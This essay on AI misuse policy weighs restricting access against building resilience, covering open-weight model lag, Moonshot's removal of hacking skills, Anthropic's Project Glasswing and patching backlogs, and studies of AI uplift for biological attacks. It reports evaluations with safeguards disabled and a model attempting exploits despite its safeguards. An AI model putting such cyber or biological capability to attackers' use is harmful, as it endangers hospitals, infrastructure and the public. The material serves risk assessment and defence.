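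Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes coping with the spread of AI itself. They think a resilient society could withstand, with little or no harm, shocks such as the theft of a model's weights or an open release that suddenly gives many people a new capability.

They sort the measures for this into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency from the developers of high-stakes systems, and technical expertise in government. The third is more direct and includes early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these measures would help however AI turns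 out. The fourth would promote competition (including through open model releases), make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this last group could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence is coherent, and they recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while staying ready to change course. This advice fits poorly with another of their principles, that policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. By their own account, open releases might fail that test. A government also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so changing course would only stop later releases.

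### Extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI and jobs but was much more worried about the dangers. He argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify "extraordinary" regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling a product because it is too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which they give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

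- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

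By this standard, some restrictions are fairly ordinary. A law against publishing the weights of an expert virologist model would be precautionary and would burden developers, but a parliament could pass it in the usual way. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls "a modest intervention", and they think testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well. They worry more about the further restrictions these could lead to. Chip controls alone cannot keep a capability scarce while companies publish weights and sell online access to their models. A government that wanted to deny everyone the capability would have to restrict both, and might then control what researchers publish and where they work.

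Kapoor and Narayanan draw on two precedents. The first is nuclear nonproliferation, which has required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable only because it is very hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, although Hendrycks and colleagues would say that chips are one. The second precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in a backdoor for government use, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

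The encryption case is a good warning against judging a tool only by its criminal uses. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so Hendrycks and colleagues' own rule would let it spread. The case is therefore weak evidence about tools that favour attackers.

Programs that search for software flaws are a closer precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan say these programs have been "superhuman" for years and free for anyone to download. Defenders had the same programs as attackers and better access to the systems under test, so the programs became a standard part of defence. Even so, at one stage in the history of internet security, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they consider efforts like Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, important but insufficient.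 They also concede that restricting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run". The remaining disagreement is largely about how long a restriction can work and what people do in the meantime.

### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had already taken a position between the two camps. She distinguishes two kinds of target. A government has a frontier target when it wants to know who is building the most advanced AI, and it can watch the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. If it wants to stop novices from hacking the power grid, it has a fixed-capability target, because the skill needed stays roughly the same. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while any fixed capability gets cheaper.

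Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium as technology advanced. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Restriction delays access to a fixed capability but cannot deny it forever, as a rough calculation shows. If training a model with a certain hacking skill costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two thirds every year, training will cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $15,000 after eight. Chip controls that made training ten times as expensive for a terrorist group would delay the group by about two years. Controls that made it a hundred times as expensive would delay the group by only about four years.

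Toner therefore treats the period before a capability becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a while. They can also lengthen it by recognising the danger sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people to make a biological weapon. During the buffer, infrastructure operators could rework their security and governments could plan for recovery from a large attack.

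The value of a longer buffer depends on how long defenders need and when they start. If water companies need 24 months to protect themselves and start right away, a capability that becomes widely available after 6 months leaves them exposed for 18 months. Another 6 months of delay would cut that to 12. But if the companies start only when the capability becomes widely available, they are exposed for 24 months however long the buffer was, so the delay postpones the damage without reducing it.

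Toner does not promise that the strategy will work. Progress could be so fast that several threats arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models the public already has much better at hacking. She also does not apply the argument to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. People have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument is also not against restrictions aimed at the frontier. Export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but Toner thinks they might limit how many organisations can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips.

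### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the buffer. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on the same index. Several leading open models were two to six months behind when they came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1, 2026. The best open model at that time, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because it increases each day until a better open model is released.

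Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of "at most a few months" is about right for models in general.

The lag seems to be longer for the skills that matter most here. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and related skills, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private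 ones. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see.

An average score can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 a set of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code it likes, came up in none of Kimi K3's 41 attempts. The strongest comparison models achieved it on 20 tasks on average, with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying. (The US standards agency NIST cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than for other models, because it rests on this one benchmark.)

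None of these figures measures Toner's buffer exactly. A laboratory may have had the capability in a private model for months before release, which would make the buffer longer for anyone who knew. The buffer could also be shorter, because people can get more out of a model without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how a model improves when it has more computing power to work through a problem or is connected to better tools. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text in its reasoning. Good ways of combining a model with tools also spread freely once people know about them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what such methods can achieve, and that most of the impressive results came from models at or near the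 frontier. They reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models become more capable, even if the very best results still need a frontier model.

### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare test of limiting dangerous capabilities at a company that publishes its models' weights. The company, Moonshot, removed hacking-related material from the data and exercises it trained the model on, but kept general coding. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also trained a version with the hacking material included, so it could measure the effect of removing it.

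*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3, released only a few months earlier, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement since that model. The rest of the improvement probably came from the general coding skill that Moonshot kept, since finding a program's flaws depends mostly on understanding the program.

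Moonshot's restraint may also have made little difference to attackers, who can download V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher without the cuts, so Moonshot did avoid giving attackers a better open model on this measure. But restraint by one publisher delays attackers only if the others do the same. A user with enough expertise might also train some of the missing skill back into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

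Narayanan and Kapoor count removing such dual-use abilities as a form of nonproliferation, and open releases as a way of promoting resilience. Moonshot did both. It argued that open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing the hacking material presumably also made the model a little worse at inspecting software.

### Delay and permanent denial

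The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor uses their own account of how technology spreads. They argue that organisations take years or decades to absorb a new technology because they must change their workflows, their rules and their staff's habits. Defenders are organisations, so they have to go through this process, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their reply to Thompson that attackers do not. If a hospital needs three years to secure its systems, and criminals need an afternoon to download a model, then giving both access on the same day favours the criminals for most of those three years. Delaying the criminals' access by even a few months would therefore be worthwhile, provided that the hospital used the time to secure its systems.

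Their premise that knowledge of how to build AI is widespread is a sound objection to trying to deny AI to states and large companies permanently. In 2026 Moonshot came within a few months of the frontier despite American chip controls, and the White House accused it of using banned chips. The premise is a much weaker objection to delaying terrorists' access. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and no known terrorist group could train anything like it, so such a group has to wait for someone else to publish a model. Restrictions therefore need to reach only the few organisations that publish the best models, rather than everyone who knows how to build one. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) makes the related point that decisions about releasing advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

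Those organisations are in different countries, however, and any one of them could end the delay. Governments have moved in different directions. China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools for finding flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

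Falling costs are a nearly decisive argument against trying to deny capabilities permanently. They are a weak argument against a delay of months, because the cost of a frontier model does not fall far enough in half a year for a small group to afford one. The premise about harsher enforcement depends on falling costs, so it is also weak against a short delay. A rule that publishers must wait six months before releasing certain weights would not require anyone to inspect server rooms. Its supporters would have to say in advance when the rule ends, as Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask of anyone who proposes such measures.

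The premise about single points of failure applies to any restriction that is the only defence, however long it lasts. It applies much less to a restriction that is one of several defences. A short delay would still let customers use slightly older open models, so fewer products would depend on the same few companies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restriction draws attention away from other defences. If they are right, a delay could lead people to prepare less.

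The record so far gives some support to that worry. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming, and they attribute this to a system in which many bodies must act together and many can block action. They conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking. Supporters of restriction can instead conclude that it would be reckless to spread a dangerous capability assuming that a government with this record will prepare for it in time.

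## Repairing software flaws that AI finds

Claude Mythos Preview, a model trained by the AI company Anthropic, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had anything similar. This was a deliberate use of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Eight months later, finding flaws has become far quicker, but repairing them has not kept up.

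### From discovery to attack

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data, stop the program or take over the machine. A researcher who finds one normally reports it privately to the maintainer, who is the company or volunteer responsible for the program. The maintainer checks that the flaw is real, writes a patch to correct it and releases the patch. Around the same time, someone usually publishes a description of the flaw under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw. Every hospital, bank and household that runs the program remains exposed until it installs the patch.

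Attackers who find a flaw before the maintainer does can exploit it while no patch exists. Others wait for the published description or patch, which shows them where to look, and attack users who have not yet installed the patch. Publication therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and the users who are slowest to update bear most of the risk.

Restricting access to a model hinders the first step of an attack by making it harder for attackers to find flaws themselves. Patching leaves attackers with the same abilities but fewer flaws to exploit, so it is a form of adaptation that also serves as prevention. Recovery, by contrast, starts only after an attack succeeds.

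Kapoor and Narayanan count patching as resilience. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people defeated the early internet worms with better patching, automated testing and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), without restricting access to computers. Anthropic combined this kind of repair with a restriction.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic launched the programme on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, which they could use to scan their own programs and open-source ones, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. It said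 it did not plan to make the model generally available.

By then Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by how defenders coped with such tools. That experience is a weaker guide to what happens next, because Mythos found flaws that the tools had missed.

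On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand of those.

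The US government then interrupted the plan with an export control directive that suspended all access to the next version, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval. The suspension took a defensive tool away from the people using it to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restriction creates single points of failure, and the suspension was such a failure, although their warning was about leaks and shared flaws rather than government orders.

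Access to Mythos is now much wider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Vetted security teams can apply to use Mythos itself. On October 6 Anthropic divided its verification programme into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), customers on any paid plan can apply. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

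In six months, Anthropic moved from choosing a short list of partners to accepting applications. The restriction's effectiveness now depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and whether Fable's safeguards hold against everyone else.

### OpenAI's billion dollars

On September 3, OpenAI made a larger offer, aimed at defenders with small budgets. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak cybersecurity models and products, together with training and technical support. Water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers in the United States come first, with partner countries to follow. OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidies within six months because it believes defenders have only a short time before AI-enabled attacks become much more common.

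Daybreak also restricts access. Its Blue level gives verified defenders OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and its Red level gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. About a week after the announcement, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body for Blue at half the normal price.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A water company can use it to search old code for flaws and draft patches, but not to hire an engineer or replace an old control system. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only to defenders with training and support. It has started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of public bodies with cybersecurity, beginning with a small group from the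 public sector and water systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that time to repair software flaws is running out, and both profit if customers believe them. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies had joined them and other large technology firms in a similar warning the week before.

### What the counts measure

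The security firm VulnCheck counted over 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. It says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

The figure measures how many flaws people found and registered, so it can rise while software gets safer. A flaw introduced in 1999 counts toward the 2026 figure if someone registers it that year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) gives further reasons for the increase, such as organizations that assign CVE numbers clearing their backlogs and researchers examining open-source projects that nobody had studied closely before.

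According to VulnCheck figures reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of these flaws, or 1,363, and this share has stayed stable. But the total has doubled, so a stable share means about twice as many exploited flaws. The share also covers only exploitation that someone has noticed, and attackers had had little time to use many of the flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 records in the first eight months of the year, and another tracker had 97,664 by November 14. If the two counts are comparable, about 40% of the year's flaws had been public for less than three months.

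Zero Day Clock does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws for reasons unrelated to attacks. The 1.4% figure shows that most known flaws never lead to a known attack, but it is therefore a poor measure of whether the danger is growing.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by the news site Krebs on Security. The figure counts patches released and does not show how many customers installed them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, adds that flaws differ greatly in how easily attackers can exploit them, so the number fixed in an update is a poor measure of the risk to defenders.

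For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for several stages of the path. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| A maintainer received a report, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| The maintainer replied | 3,635 |
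| The maintainer released a patch | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed but had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the same outside check, and some of those may be false alarms.

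The best measure of repair here is the 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, about one report in eight, but a lower figure is often quoted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger and are among the 629 with a released patch.

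VulnCheck also saw a warning in the ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. It had predicted that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. The rise therefore shows mainly that Claude had found many flaws more than once. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, so it has a commercial interest in this debate as well.)

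None of these figures covers all of Project Glasswing. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic said in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but nobody outside those companies can tell how many they repaired.

If maintainers of open-source software released all 629 patches in the seven months after the launch, they averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, they would need more than four years for the remaining 4,458 reports. This is a rough upper estimate, since many reports are recent and some will need no patch. But Anthropic forecast that defenders would have 6 to 12 months from June, and 32,000 candidates still await outside review.

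### Attackers get faster

Several firms have found that attackers now exploit new flaws sooner, though the firms' figures differ widely. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future said the average had dropped from 72 hours to 24 (Carrier Management, 2026). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses figures from another firm, Rapid7.

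These firms watch different flaws and may measure from different starting points, so no single figure is a reliable measure of the speed of attack. A planner needs to know how many attacks come before a typical organisation has installed the patch. The ratings agency Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. On any of the three measures, many attacks come within those three months.

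There can be little time to repair a flaw once it is published. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep patient records. On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR's flaws and set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses.

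The targets were decoys, so the figures do not show how many clinics were harmed. But a clinic that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that period. It would have needed someone to install the patch the same day or a way to keep treating patients with its records offline.

Defenders who cannot install every patch at once need to fix the most dangerous flaws first. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to consider whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. That check is part of recovery, since the patch may have come too late.

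The method depends on someone noticing the attacks. On December 4, none of the OpenEMR flaws was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, although VulnCheck had seen attackers use eight of them. An organisation that relied only on that catalogue would have ranked them too low.

### When a patch causes the outage

Installing patches faster has its own risk, because a patch can conflict with other software or contain a new mistake. Organisations therefore usually test a patch on a few machines first, but someone in a hurry may skip that step.

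Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

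This case shows that even an agency with great technical expertise can disrupt its own work by repairing software. It is the only case officially attributed to patching, so it would be wrong to blame patching for all of that week's problems.

Whether a firm should install a patch before testing it depends on the flaw, as the expected-loss calculation shows. Suppose an attack would cost the firm $1 million, and an untested patch has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100,000 outage, for an expected cost of $500. If a newly published flaw has a 1.4% chance of being exploited anywhere, and attackers who exploit it would reach this firm one time in 100, the firm's chance of an attack is 0.014% and its expected loss is $140. That is less than $500, so the firm should test the patch first. If attackers are already using the flaw against similar systems, and the firm's chance of an attack is 5%, its expected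 loss is $50,000 and it should install the patch at once.

A firm can also make fast patching safer by updating a tenth of its machines at a time, keeping the previous version ready to restore, and rehearsing how to work while a system is down. These measures limit the damage from a bad patch, so the firm can patch sooner. The rehearsals help equally with an attack.

### Who gains from automated flaw-finding

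Some good evidence supports the claim that automated flaw-finding favours defenders, who can search their own code first. APNIC cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as an example of how a team with AI can find and fix hundreds of problems in a single release cycle. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher judged in July that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. The Next Web reports roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

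VulnCheck found the same pattern in flaws credited to Anthropic. By November 9, it had traced 442 CVE records to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total, and only two of those flaws had led to known attacks. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the exploitation rate alone doesn't show whether attackers had no interest in the flaws or maintainers repaired them before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the programme.

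Large software companies gain the most from a short restriction on everyone else's access to Mythos, because they had access from the first day and can use the extra months to repair flaws. Microsoft, for example, employs people who can check thousands of findings and write the patches, and it can send updates directly to customers' machines.

Volunteer maintainers are in a much weaker position. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November 6. Of the 34 he had analysed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision. Someone had to spend time on each one. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help. This speeds up repair but lets attackers read about a flaw before it is patched.

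More credits for finding flaws could make this problem worse, because the people who know the code are already short of time. Anthropic recognises that human review limits the pace, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, with patching as one of the priorities. Careful checking before a report goes out also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-based search for flaws that verifies each finding and includes evidence the maintainer can reproduce. By Cornelißen's own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is far higher than Anthropic's rate, though a search of 15 projects is much easier to manage than one of 680.

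Another problem for hospitals and schools is that they write little of the software they use. If a model finds a flaw in a scanner's software, the hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to patch it, then find time to take the scanner out of service. Better flaw-finding may even make the hospital less secure for a while, since attackers can exploit each published flaw until the hospital patches it. Help with installation, automatic updates and spare equipment would therefore do more for many hospitals than access to Mythos.

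Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing and bug bounties to spread well beyond technology companies. Events in 2026 support this, but they also strengthen the case for temporarily restricting access. If attackers had had access to Mythos in April, they could have searched for flaws while hospitals were still waiting for their suppliers' patches.

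## Preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks

Deaths from a biological attack are irrecoverable losses in the sense of the expected-loss model, unlike hospital records, which can be restored after a cyberattack. A contagious disease also spreads without further help from the attacker, so the attacker may need to succeed only once. The response to an outbreak reduces harm only by stopping further infections, so resilience depends on how early people act and how much they can slow the disease.

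### From the model to the vaccine

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers prevention, detection, attribution (finding out who was responsible), response and resilience, in that order. The table lists the main defences in a similar order, starting with the attacker's first question to a chatbot and ending with the treatment of the sick.

| Defence | When it acts | What it helps against |
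|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards and filtered training data | While the attacker is planning | Only attacks that use AI |
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | When the attacker buys material | Attacks that use synthetic DNA, with or without AI |
| Early detection | After the first infections | Any outbreak |
| Protective equipment and clean indoor air | While the disease spreads | Any outbreak, though clean air helps mainly with airborne diseases |
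| Vaccines and treatments | Once people have developed and made them | Any outbreak |

Only the defences in the top row are specific to AI. Those in the bottom three rows would also help in a natural pandemic, so they would be worth funding even if nobody ever attacked. OpenAI's action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, likewise counts natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse as biological threats.

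Narayanan and Kapoor think the right response is to strengthen existing biosecurity, because AI adds little that is new. They have a good case, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill whether the instructions come from a chatbot or a textbook, and a vaccine works equally well in both cases. But they assume that AI gives attackers little help and that existing biosecurity is, or soon could be, strong enough to provide most of the protection.

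### How much AI helps novices

Early studies found little "uplift", the researchers' word for what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of these studies. In an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams planned attacks about equally well with and without a language model.

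Both studies tested knowledge and planning, which are much easier than laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

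With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. At the success rates that occurred, Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

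*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, 56 people with AI appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%, although the 29 may also have been the most able participants, which would make the stage look easier than it was. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

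AI made a much larger difference on work that people can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them and could improve with practice.

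In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers and outside specialists tested attack planning, a task between answering questions and working in a laboratory. People with a little relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a language model from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned without the model, then revised their plans with it the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

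The newest trial uses a different baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices planned a biological attack with either the new model Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. Beam helped less, though the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with one already available is a sensible way to judge how much its release adds to the risk. But if each developer compares its model only with the best one available, a long series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

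Other researchers are more worried. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND study by Brent and McKelvey, which found that current models can guide users through the technical processes for developing biological weapons. That study used different methods and measured different outcomes from RAND's earlier exercise, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that the inexperience of would-be attackers is a poor safeguard. By contrast, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a whole design task.

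Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI adds little fairly described novices' laboratory work in mid-2025. It is already wrong for computer-based work, and the laboratory result comes from models that are now more than a year old. Even a modest effect, such as making each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, would raise the expected loss by 40%, which is an enormous increase for an event on the scale of a pandemic.

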